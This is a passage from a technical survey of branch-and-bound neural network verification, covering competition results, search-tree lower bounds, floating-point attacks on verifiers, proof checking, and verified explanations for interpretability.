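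Learned rules carry over to some networks outside their training data. Lu and Kumar trained their model only on the base network, yet it reduced the number of branches by about half on the wide and deep networks. Those networks classify the same kind of images, and Lu and Kumar assume that the data, features and bounding method stay the same. For the safety properties, Swisa and Katz trained one program on about 5% of the problems and tested it across all 45 aircraft networks, which share a single architecture. Swisa and Katz leave networks of other sizes to future work.

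Hand-made scores need no training, but neither BaBSR nor the directional gap works well on every network. For an unfamiliar network, testing a shortlist is safer, because the verifier computes each candidate's effect on the actual node before choosing. A learned rule could supply the shortlist, as Davis and colleagues suggest, and a bad prediction would then waste a test instead of a split.

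## Measured performance and the limits of scale

The best combination of bounds, splits and search order depends on the network, and it has changed as verifiers have moved to faster hardware. In a 2020 comparison on small networks, methods that visited few nodes and spent more computation on each did best, whereas the leading verifiers of 2026 use a GPU to process many nodes quickly.

### The comparison of 2020

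Bunel and colleagues gave each method one processor core, 20 GB of memory and two hours per property, or one hour on the digit networks. On the 188 properties of the aircraft networks, the best method split on inputs, used quick bounds to choose which input to split, and recomputed every intermediate bound with linear programs. It solved 98.40% of the properties within an hour. Reluplex, the best of the existing methods, solved 79.26% in two hours, and the new method reached that level in about a hundredth of the time.

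| Method | Seconds per node |
|---|---|
| Branch and bound, splitting the longest input range | 2.11 |
| Branch and bound, choosing the input with quick bounds | 1.81 |
| Branch and bound, splitting the first undecided unit | 1.69 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 |
| Integer-programming solver | 0.017 |
| Planet | 0.0015 |

At these rates, the winning method could visit about 2,000 nodes in its one-hour run. Planet could visit 4.8 million in two hours but solved fewer properties.

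The comparison was not entirely fair to the older tools. Reluplex and Planet used GLPK to solve their linear programs, while the other methods used Gurobi, which is potentially faster. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the integer-programming method also used Gurobi and solved fewer aircraft properties than Reluplex. The new methods also needed far fewer nodes, and the node count does not depend on solver speed.

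On larger networks, solving linear programs at each node took too long to be worthwhile. Bunel and colleagues compared two digit-classification networks with the same structure but different sizes, 1,226 and 4,804 ReLU units. A linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and more than 2 seconds on the larger one (elsewhere the paper gives more than 5). Even at 2 seconds per program, a search that solves one program per node can process only 1,800 nodes in an hour. In a preliminary test with a 100-second limit, Planet and Reluplex failed on every easy property.

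The method that did best overall on these networks used intermediate bounds that were quick to compute and chose its splits with the BaBSR score. It clearly beat the integer-programming solver on the larger network. On the smaller one, it did better than the solver on easy properties and slightly worse on the hardest. Bunel and colleagues suspect that the score becomes less reliable after many splits, and that the search on the larger network never got deep enough for this to matter.

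The integer-programming solver outperformed every other method tested on the 81 small networks made of two identical halves. It needed nothing specific to neural networks except good intermediate bounds. Bunel and colleagues expect it to do worse on larger networks of this kind.

### The verification competition

Researchers have held an annual competition for neural network verifiers, VNN-COMP, since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results, which the organisers presented in Lisbon in July. The main rules are:

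- **Problems.** Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Whoever proposes a test set also chooses its limits, which should add up to no more than six hours. In 2026 the limit was 20 seconds for small text classifiers, 116 seconds for the aircraft networks and an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.
- **Hardware.** The organisers run every verifier on rented machines of similar cost. Most teams choose one with a 24 GB GPU.
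- **Points.** A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150. Speed earns nothing extra. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best verifier on each test set scores 100.
- **Tracks.** The regular track contains the test sets that at least half of the participants voted for. The others go into an extended track.

The table lists the top three places in the regular track. The 2025 results come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

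| Year | Verifier | Score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 of 1,600 | 2,575 of 2,699 |
| 2025 | NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| 2025 | PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 of 2,400 | 3,164 of 3,373 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |

Vibecheck was new in 2026. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. It solved only 56 fewer problems than α,β-CROWN, which researchers have developed over many years.

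The 2025 organisers noted that the best tools seemed to be converging on branch and bound combined with bound propagation on a GPU, and the 2026 report repeats this. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 aircraft problems within the 116-second limit. A GPU is not essential for this, since the verifier nnenum also solved all of them in 2025 on a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU.

The share of problems solved is a poor guide to performance on large networks, because almost a third of the 2026 problems concern text classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (weights and biases). Comparisons between years also need care. On the 100-category image set, α,β-CROWN solved 129 of 200 problems in 2025 and 160 in 2026. NeuralSAT rose from 112 to 137, although both reports list the same version of its code. Some of the gain may therefore come from an easier selection of images.

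The SuperSimple entry gives a rough idea of how much the search itself contributes, because it never splits. It runs a gradient attack, then tries to prove the property by bound propagation with tuned slopes.

| Test set | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Proofs, SuperSimple | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 139 | 54 | 47 | 38 |
| Small images, short time limit | 25 | 21 | 127 | 126 |
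| Images in 100 categories | 127 | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Networks trained to be verifiable | 27 | 0 | 11 | 11 |

SuperSimple found almost all the counterexamples, so splitting matters mainly for proofs. The zeros exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the 100-category set, had already removed the images that basic bound propagation could prove robust.

Competition teams can adapt their verifiers to the test sets, which ordinary users may not be able to do. König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, ran eight complete verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers from the research literature. Each pixel in a test image could change by up to 0.012. The table covers the ReLU networks without max pooling, with 2,500 digit problems and 2,500 colour-image problems.

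| Verifiers and images | Solved by at least one | Solved by all |
|---|---|---|
| Three GPU verifiers, digits | 2,308 | 948 |
| Three GPU verifiers, colour images | 2,364 | 1,048 |
| Five CPU verifiers, digits | 1,913 | 42 |
| Five CPU verifiers, colour images | 972 | 0 |

The verifiers often succeeded on different problems, so someone with an unfamiliar network may do better by running several than by running only the competition winner. A verifier can solve a problem by proving robustness or by finding a violation, and 2,262 of the 2,364 colour-image problems that the GPU verifiers solved were violations.

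### What makes a problem hard

Bunel and colleagues started from a network with ten inputs and four layers of 25 units, and changed one parameter at a time. Problems took longer to solve when the network had more inputs or wider layers, or when the margin was smaller, meaning that the minimum was closer to zero. This held for nearly all the methods, which suggests that some problems are hard in themselves and not just for a particular verifier. But the trends are rough, because the set has only 27 networks.

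The margin matters because a node's lower bound equals its true minimum minus the relaxation error. To prove f > 0, the search has to keep splitting until the error at every unsplit node is smaller than that node's minimum. If the minimum is 0.01, an error of 0.01 or more forces another split.

A wider input region makes more units unstable and increases the error of each one. For a unit whose input ranges from l to u, the triangle's error is largest at an input of 0, where it equals u|l|/(u − l). Doubling both l and u doubles this error. The table shows the effect in the worked network for regions centred on x = 1.

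| Range of x | Unstable units | True minimum | Lower bound at the root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −0.5 to 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −1.5 to 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.55 |
| −2 to 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first three regions need no split to prove f > 0, but the last does, even though it has the same true minimum as the third.

Unstable units can make a problem harder even when the function and the input region stay the same. ReluSplitter, one of the competition's test sets, contains networks rewritten to turn stable units into unstable ones without changing the output. This could be done in the worked network by replacing unit h₀, which always equals x + 4, with the equivalent expression 4 + max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The replacement adds two unstable units and lowers the root's lower bound from −2.5 to −4. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved 171 of the 220 ReluSplitter problems, which included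 both original and rewritten networks.

### A lower bound on the size of the tree

Some networks provably require an enormous search tree. The two-unit network of Xu and colleagues outputs max(0, x) − max(0, x) for x between −1 and 1. At x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows the second unit to output 0.5 while the first outputs 0, so the lower bound is −0.5. Splitting on either unit and updating the other's range gives the exact answer, 0.

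Now put n of these pairs side by side, each with its own input, and let f be 0.5 plus the sum of their outputs. The property f > 0 is true, because f is always 0.5. Since the pairs share no inputs, a split in one pair does nothing for the others. If a node has m pairs with no split, its lower bound is at most

0.5 − 0.5m,

which is positive only when m is 0. So every path to a closed node needs at least n splits. No node closes early by being empty, because setting every input to 0 is consistent with any combination of splits. The tree therefore has at least 2ⁿ leaves. With 50 pairs, or 100 ReLU units in a single hidden layer, that is more than 10¹⁵ leaves, whatever the splitting rule or search order.

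This lower bound applies to searches that split on units, use the triangle relaxation and compute each unit's range from the input region and the splits alone. If the relaxation also included the constraint that the two outputs in each pair are equal, it would prove the property without splitting. Froese and colleagues' result on listing linear regions covers all algorithms, but it depends on an unproved assumption about 3-SAT.

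### Networks trained to be verifiable

Training can make proofs much easier. Certified training bounds the network's outputs over a small region around each training image and adds a penalty when those bounds allow a wrong answer. Training can reduce this penalty by keeping the ranges of the network's units narrow or away from zero, which leaves fewer unstable units and smaller triangles. Even training for smaller weights can help, as it did in experiments by Anderson, Huchette and colleagues.

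Networks trained with certified methods can still be hard to verify. For a new test set in the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a recent certified training method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues report the results. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust.

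| Images and permitted change per pixel | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 10 categories, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 10 categories, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 10 categories, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| 200 categories, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
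| 200 categories, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The verifier finished 95% of the 60,000 problems. Surprisingly, problems that allowed changes of 8/255 were easier than those that allowed 2/255, probably because each network was trained for its own permitted change, and training for a larger change forces the network to be simpler. It also lowers ordinary accuracy, from about 84% to 57%.

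Unfinished proofs also make it hard to compare networks. For changes of 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one. But if all its images with unfinished proofs were robust, its true robust accuracy would be 74.6%, while the standard network's could be no higher than 72.6%. The results therefore do not show which network is more robust. Ladner and colleagues describe complete verification as a growing bottleneck for this kind of training.

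### The largest networks

The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 VGG16 problems, with 17 proofs and one counterexample. Some of these problems allow only a single pixel to change, which probably leaves most of the units stable. The proofs cover only a few small regions of the input space, so they do not verify the network for every image it might receive.

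Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. The competition includes two vision transformers, which use the same basic architecture as language models, with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved 125 of the 200 problems for these networks, and no other verifier solved more than 83. The test set leaves out problems that an attack or basic bound propagation can settle, so it is harder than a random selection. The test set's designers also made the transformers unusually shallow and narrow, and replaced one type of layer with a simpler one.

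Language models are far larger than any of these. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the larger of the two vision transformers. Transformers also multiply computed values by one another, so fixing every ReLU unit as active or inactive would not make them linear. A verifier has to relax these multiplications too, and needs other kinds of split to tighten the relaxations.

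The competition's text problems avoid this difficulty by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small classifier with 30 inputs and 128 ReLU units. The input region is the smallest box that contains the numbers for several rewordings of a sentence. A successful proof covers every point in that box, but a new rewording may fall outside it.

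## Numerical error and checkable proofs

The argument that branch and bound returns the right answer assumes exact arithmetic. Solvers, bound propagation and the networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. The double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The size of the error can depend on the order of the operations. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of 10²⁰ + 2020 − 10²⁰. A computer gets 0 if it works from left to right, but 2020 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding 2020.

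Rounding can make a lower bound slightly too high, so that the search prunes a node containing the minimum. It can also affect the incumbent, because the verifier and the deployed network may compute different outputs from the same input.

### A node pruned by mistake

A linear-programming solver stops when its solution is optimal to within a tolerance. With a common default setting, the simplex method stops at a corner if no edge improves the objective by more than 0.000001 per unit. This is usually harmless, but not if the whole objective is tiny.

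In the worked network, the property f > 1.5 is false because f is 1 at x = 3. The property is equivalent to g > 0, where g = (f − 1.5)/10⁷. If the solver starts on the root's program at x = −4, the relaxed value of f is 5 and that of g is 3.5 × 10⁻⁷. Increasing x lowers f by 2.5 per unit but lowers g by only 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the tolerance. The solver therefore accepts this corner as optimal and returns 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ as a lower bound on g. Because this bound is positive, the search prunes the root and reports that the property holds, even though the true relaxed minimum of g is −4 × 10⁻⁷.

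Solvers rescale problems to avoid this kind of mistake, so a real solver might get this example right. But rescaling is a heuristic and doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

Solvers also have a tolerance for violated constraints. Accepting a point just outside the allowed region can only lower the bound, which is safe for a proof. However, a solver may also report that a node is infeasible when it contains a very thin region of real inputs, which can invalidate the proof.

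### Attacks on verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that ordinary trained networks can violate a complete verifier's claims. They used MIPVerify and two small image classifiers. For each test image, their method does the following:

1. It dims the image until MIPVerify only just calls it robust.
2. It uses the verifier to find the permitted change that brings the image closest to a misclassification.
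3. It adds random noise of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, staying within the permitted region, until rounding errors in the deployed network tip the result over.

They tried this on 32 images from each of two data sets, with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. It worked in 82 of the 320 cases.

| How the network computes convolutions | Digits, out of 32 | Colour images, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|
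| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors. All five compute the same function in exact arithmetic, but each has its own set of failures.

These images are so close to the edge of robustness that a looser verifier would fail to prove them robust. CROWN, for example, proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the dimmed ones. Using a looser verifier no longer protects against the attack if the attacker also designs the network. Jia and Rinard built a network in which a rounding error alone determines the class. CROWN declared it robust, but they found misclassified inputs for all five implementations. A later layer can multiply the tiny difference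 caused by rounding by ten million, so the final scores look normal.

The attack by Zombori and colleagues uses very large weights to hide a failure that does not depend on a narrow margin. For some inputs, one unit in their network receives ω − ω + 1, where ω is above 2⁵³. The deployed network adds the 1 last and gets the correct result, 1, which switches the classification. If the solver inside MIPVerify adds in another order, it gets 0, and the second class seems unreachable. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 parameter settings with the solvers Gurobi, CPLEX and GLPK, and MIPVerify reported every time that no counterexample existed.

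A weight of 2⁵⁴ is easy to spot, so they also spread it over 20 or 50 layers. With 50 layers, the typical weight is about 2. MIPVerify still missed the failure in more than 92% of cases at ω = 2⁵⁴, and in every case with a larger ω. They then used the construction to hide a backdoor in a digit classifier. The backdoor is triggered when the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05. A very small random change to the weights defeats this attack, but they expect others are possible.

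A verifier can guard against its own rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that the range always contains the exact value. *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that the deployed network's output can still fall outside this range, because the network makes rounding errors too. For example, let ω be 2⁶⁰, where neighbouring double-precision numbers are 256 apart. A verifier that computes (ω − ω) + 1 correctly gets a range from 1 to 1, but a deployed network that computes (ω + 1) − ω gets 0. An attacker can build such a sum into a network so that it misbehaves only on particular hardware or software. The paper's attacks succeeded against every verifier tested.

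### Wrong answers in the 2025 competition

A verifier can give wrong results even when nobody is attacking it. Kaulen and colleagues counted incorrect results in the regular track of the 2025 competition, including claimed violations that came without a valid counterexample. They scored the results once under the official rule, which accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organisers ran the network, and once under an alternative that allowed it to miss by up to 0.000001.

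| Verifier | Incorrect, exact violation required | Incorrect, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The stricter rule produces fewer errors because a false proof counts as wrong only when someone supplies an accepted counterexample. The numbers in the first column are almost certainly too low. On the 200 problems with 100-category images, the official scoring credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 counterexamples. These total 219, so at least 19 problems counted as both proved and refuted. With the tolerance, 19 of NNV's proofs became errors, and NNV dropped from first place to last on that set.

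The second column can err in the other direction. A counterexample that misses by 0.000001 is not a counterexample, so a verifier that answers "holds" despite it may be right. This could explain PyRAT's two errors, since its developers designed it to account for rounding. SobolBox's total is weak evidence about numerical error, because the tool samples inputs and its developer describes its "holds" answers as unsound.

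The organisers introduced the tolerance because the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, a problem they had not met in earlier years. They suggest research into counterexamples that work on every platform.

Two of the test sets have known answers, so they can expose errors even when the verifiers all agree:

- **SoundnessBench** contains 50 false properties, with counterexamples deliberately placed where gradient attacks are unlikely to find them. Any "holds" is therefore a mistake. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the set, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT found 30 but wrongly proved 12 of the others, and CORA wrongly proved 18 and found none.
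- **SAT ReLU** turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas into networks with one hidden layer, using an encoding inspired by the NP-completeness proof of Katz and colleagues. Half the formulas have a solution, which makes the property false, and half do not. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA answered all 100 correctly. PyRAT found all 50 counterexamples but only nine of the proofs, with no errors. SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers.

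CORA was perfect on one set and had no correct answers on the other, which shows why both kinds of test are useful. The official scoring did not use the known answers, and it awarded points for the 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench. The organisers plan to use known answers as the ground truth in future.

### Safer bounds and incumbents

A solver's bound is safer if the verifier recomputes it from the solver's multipliers for the constraints. As in β-CROWN, any nonnegative multipliers give a valid bound, even if they are inaccurate. In the example with g, stopping at x = −4 corresponds to the linear bound f ≥ −5 − 2.5x, whose minimum is −15. The recomputed bound on g is therefore −1.65 × 10⁻⁶, and the root stays open. The recomputation needs outward rounding too, but it is short.

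For incumbents, the simplest remedy is to run every candidate through the deployed network on the same hardware and software, which takes one forward pass each. If the output is only just below zero, the search can continue until it finds a counterexample whose output is well below zero, since that is more likely to remain valid on other hardware or software.

Proofs about the deployed network are harder because they must account for the network's own rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that no fixed allowance for this error, whether a slightly larger verified region or a small positive margin, is safe for every network. A sound allowance has to bound the rounding error of the particular implementation, so switching to a faster convolution algorithm can invalidate it. Solving the integer program in exact fractions would remove the solver's errors, but the result would hold only for a network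 that also runs in exact arithmetic.

They also suggest restricting the network itself. If every activation is a multiple of one fixed number and every weight a multiple of another, each exact result is a multiple of their product. As long as that product is more than twice the largest possible error, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The verifier's results then match the network's exactly. However, the network must use this coarser arithmetic, and researchers have studied robust training much less for such networks.

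### Evidence for a single node

A counterexample can be checked directly, but most verifiers provide no evidence when they report that a property holds. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer point out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025) that this result comes from programs of more than 20,000 lines. A verifier that produces proofs records the steps behind its result in a form that a much simpler program can check.

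For one node, the multipliers are enough. In the child of the worked network where h₂ is active, h₂ equals x, so f = 1 − 4x + 3h₁ + 3h₃. This is the same as

f = 1 + 3(h₁ − x − 1) + (h₃ − x + 3) + 2h₃.

The relaxed program requires h₁ ≥ x + 1, h₃ ≥ x − 3 and h₃ ≥ 0, so nothing added to the 1 can be negative, and f is at least 1. The multipliers are 3, 1 and 2. In the inactive child, h₂ is 0 and

f = 2 + (h₁ − x − 1) + 2h₁ + 3h₃,

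so f is at least 2. Finding the multipliers takes a solver, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the general conditions. Write the node's constraints as Av ≤ b, where v lists all the program's variables, and let λ be the list of multipliers. The checker uses exact fractions:

| Claim | Conditions |
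|---|---|
| g·v is at most β | λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = gᵀ, λᵀb ≤ β |
| The node is empty | λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0, λᵀb < 0 |

The first row also covers lower bounds on f, since a lower bound on f is an upper bound on −f. The second row describes the kind of contradiction that PICID uses to shorten clauses. For the contradictory constraints x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 3, both multipliers are 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that every infeasible linear program has such multipliers.

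### From nodes to a whole proof

The split on h₂ and the two lists of multipliers together prove that f is at least 1 for every x from −4 to 4. The checker has to confirm that the root describes the right network and property, that each split covers both states of a unit, and that the multipliers at every leaf are valid.

This example needs no intermediate bounds, because it uses only the lower edges of the triangles. The upper edge depends on l and u, so a proof that uses it must justify those bounds as well.

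Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added this to Marabou. Their version looks for contradictions instead of lower bounds, with the property's violation as one of the constraints. They illustrate it on a network with inputs x₁ from 2 to 3 and x₂ from −1 to 1. Its first unit receives x₁ − x₂, its second receives −2 times the first unit's output, and the second unit's output is y. The proof that y cannot lie between 0.25 and 0.5 has three leaves:

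- If the first unit is inactive, x₁ − x₂ must be at most 0, but it is at least 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, y is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, the second unit's input must be at least 0, but it is at most −2.

Marabou tightens bounds thousands of times during a search, and storing a justification for each change would take too much memory. Isac and colleagues instead keep one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and update each list when its bound changes. Some deductions rely on the ReLU itself and have no such list. The proof includes these as lemmas, which the checker compares with a fixed set of permitted rules.

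Isac and colleagues tested the method on 180 aircraft problems, of which Marabou proved 113. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 each. The check failed at 77 leaves in 16 of the proofs, and the other 97 proofs passed completely. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 failed leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic. It confirmed that all of them were infeasible, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's answers were also right for the 16 problems whose proofs had failed the check.

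Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. Checking them was faster than solving the problems "by a factor of 66.5%", which could mean that checking took a third or two-thirds as long as solving. But Isac and colleagues had to switch off several of Marabou's bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the full slowdown for a user may be larger.

Proofs can also get very large. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduces their size by 37% to 82%, and the checking time by 30% to 88%, by removing facts that the final contradictions do not need. This cannot make every proof short, because any proof of this kind for the network of 50 independent pairs in the previous section has at least 2⁵⁰ leaves. A method that always produced proofs of polynomial length would show that NP equals coNP, which is a major open question in complexity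 theory.

The checker needs to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) rewrote it in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proved the new checker correct.

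Verifiers produce evidence in different forms. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) distinguishes verifiers that divide the input region and bound the output on each part from those that show that every activation state is inconsistent with a violation. Others propagate sets of values forward through the network. A common proof format would have to support all of these forms. Kaulen and colleagues nevertheless name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

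### Outside the proof

A checked proof establishes that the stated property holds for the stated network, but not that the property is the one the user needed. If the input region leaves out a sensor fault that occurs in practice, the proof does not cover that fault. Software can also introduce errors before the proof starts, when it converts the network file into constraints. In the experiments by Isac and colleagues, Marabou simplified each problem first, and the proofs did not cover that step.

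The proof also assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. For the worked network, it shows that the exact output is at least 1. The deployed output is guaranteed to be positive only if its rounding error is always below 1, and proving that requires a separate analysis of the software and hardware that run the network.

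## Exact optima as a tool for interpretability

To explain how a trained network produces its outputs, interpretability researchers often use feature visualisation, in which they search for an input that makes a chosen hidden unit respond strongly, hoping it will show what the unit detects. They usually search by gradient ascent, which can miss the input that gives the unit its highest output. Branch and bound finds that input and proves that no other allowed input produces a higher output. Setting up the problem only requires removing the later layers, so that the hidden unit becomes the network's output.

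The proof is most useful for claims about what a unit does not do. If gradient ascent never activates a unit, either the unit is always inactive or the search has failed. A proved maximum of zero shows that the unit is inactive throughout the region. Likewise, the claim that a unit responds to only one kind of input is about its maximum over all other inputs, so no number of examples can prove it.

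### The strongest input for a unit

In 2017, Fischetti and Jo computed the exact maximum output of each unit in a digit-recognition network with three hidden layers of eight units and 93% accuracy. They searched over all possible images of 28 by 28 pixels, where each pixel could take any shade from black to white. The solver finished each problem within a second when the bounds were tightened, and was more than ten times slower when they were not. Their preliminary gradient method often failed to find any input that activated the unit.

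Strong and colleagues suggested the same use in 2020 and wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had tried it with global optimisers. Fischetti and Jo had already done so, though only on a tiny network. They report that their integer programs took an hour or more for networks with 104 or 186 hidden units.

The optimal images showed no recognisable pattern. For a unit in the first layer, this can happen because the unit's input is a weighted sum of the pixels. The optimum therefore makes every pixel with a positive weight white and every pixel with a negative weight black, however small the weight. Pixels near the edge of a digit image are almost always black, so training leaves their weights close to their random starting values. The optimal image still shows these pixels at full contrast.

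An exact maximum over all possible images may therefore reveal little about how the network handles digits. The maximum is only as meaningful as the input region. In the worked network, the maximum of f for x between −4 and 4 is 5, at x = −4. If real inputs never fall below −2, that input never occurs, and the relevant maximum is 4, at x = 0. Choosing a region is much harder for images, because no short list of linear constraints separates digits from everything else. Most of the work described below uses small boxes around real images.

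### Pixels that are enough for a decision

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022), in *VeriX*, use a verifier to explain single decisions. Their explanation is a set of pixels that is provably sufficient: if these pixels keep their values, the decision stays the same however the other pixels change, up to a limit of ε per pixel. The procedure begins with every pixel fixed and considers the pixels one at a time:

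1. Ask the verifier whether the decision can change when this pixel and all the pixels already freed vary by up to ε.
2. If it cannot, free this pixel too.
3. If it can, keep the pixel fixed and add it to the explanation. The verifier's counterexample shows a change that would alter the decision.

Each explanation takes one verifier call per pixel, which means 784 calls for a digit and 1,458 for the taxiway images that Wu and colleagues also tested. With a complete verifier, one pass is enough, because a pixel that fails the test when few others are free would also fail when more are free. The final explanation therefore contains no pixel that could be left out. Testing the pixels in a different order may still give a smaller explanation. Wu and colleagues start with the pixels that affect the network's confidence least when deleted or inverted. On digits, explanations averaged 181 pixels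 with this order, compared with 294 with a random order.

The table compares VeriX with Anchors and LIME, two popular methods that offer no guarantee. The limit ε was 5% for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs.

| Method | Digits, pixels | Digits, seconds | Signs, pixels | Signs, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX, complete verifier | 181 | 175 | 357 | 854 |
| VeriX, bound propagation only | 331 | 106 | 385 | 858 |
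| Anchors | 495 | 13 | 558 | 26 |
| LIME | 433 | 9 | 453 | 8 |

The first two rows show the effect of the search. Without it, the verifier fails to prove that many pixels are irrelevant, so the explanations for digits become almost twice as large. For traffic signs, the permitted change is so small that bound propagation is usually enough.

Wu and colleagues also pasted each Anchors explanation onto 1,000 other images from the same data set. The network's decision stayed the same on all of them for only 37% of the digit explanations and 15% of the traffic-sign ones. But this test changes the background by far more than 5%, so VeriX explanations might fail it too.

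### Fewer and faster calls

A successor, VeriX+, tests many pixels in one call and halves any batch that fails. A single call frees all 784 pixels if none matters, but if every pixel matters, halving takes 1,567 calls, about twice as many as testing them one by one.

De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe FaVeX, which starts with batches and switches to single pixels after the first failure on a batch of one. It also reuses earlier work in two ways:

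- **Search trees.** Consecutive calls differ by only a pixel or so, and similar splits are likely to work again. FaVeX can therefore start from the leaves of the previous tree instead of the root. This is safe because the leaves together cover every activation state, and the verifier computes a new bound for each one. Learned clauses would not be safe to reuse here, because each newly freed pixel enlarges the region.
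- **Near misses.** FaVeX keeps the input that came closest to changing the decision in the previous attack, and varies only the newly added pixel.

On a traffic-sign network with 100 ReLU units, an explanation took 688 seconds with single pixels and 477 seconds with batches. Reusing the trees cut the batch time to 275 seconds, adding the near-miss attack cut it to 55, and then switching to single pixels cut it to 30. Reusing the trees did not help on much larger networks.

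The largest networks in these experiments have about 230,000 ReLU units, and De Palma and colleagues allowed 60 seconds per verifier call. Under the usual definition, the explanation includes a pixel if the call for that pixel times out. For digits, the average explanation contained 452 of the 784 pixels and took four hours to compute. The verifier did not find a counterexample for any of those 452 pixels, so the size of such an explanation may depend more on the verifier than on the network.

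De Palma and colleagues therefore propose a different definition, which labels these pixels "unknown" and lets them vary in later calls. This enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. Across only three images, the explanations then averaged 207 pixels with a counterexample and 249 unknown pixels, and took an average of 74 minutes. However, the counterexamples are weaker evidence than those in VeriX, because they can also change the unknown pixels, and the verifier has not ruled out that those changes alone would alter the decision.

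### Circuits with guarantees

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to break a network down into parts with understandable roles. A circuit is a sub-network that they believe is responsible for a particular behaviour. To test a circuit, they patch all the other components, which means replacing their values, for example with zeros or averages, and check whether the output stays nearly the same. They normally do this on a sample of inputs.

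In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use the α,β-CROWN verifier to test a circuit over whole input regions. They combine the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. Both halves receive the same input, and components outside the circuit are replaced by constants in the circuit's half. The verifier then tries to prove that the two outputs differ by at most a tolerance δ throughout the region.

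In the worked network, a circuit's missing units are replaced with their averages, which are 6, 3, 2 and 0 for h₀ to h₃, and its output must stay within 0.25 of the true output. A circuit with no units always outputs 2, so it passes at x = 2, where 2 is the correct value. But over the region from x = 1.5 to 2.5, the true output falls from 2.5 to 1.5, so the error reaches 0.5 and the verifier rejects the circuit.

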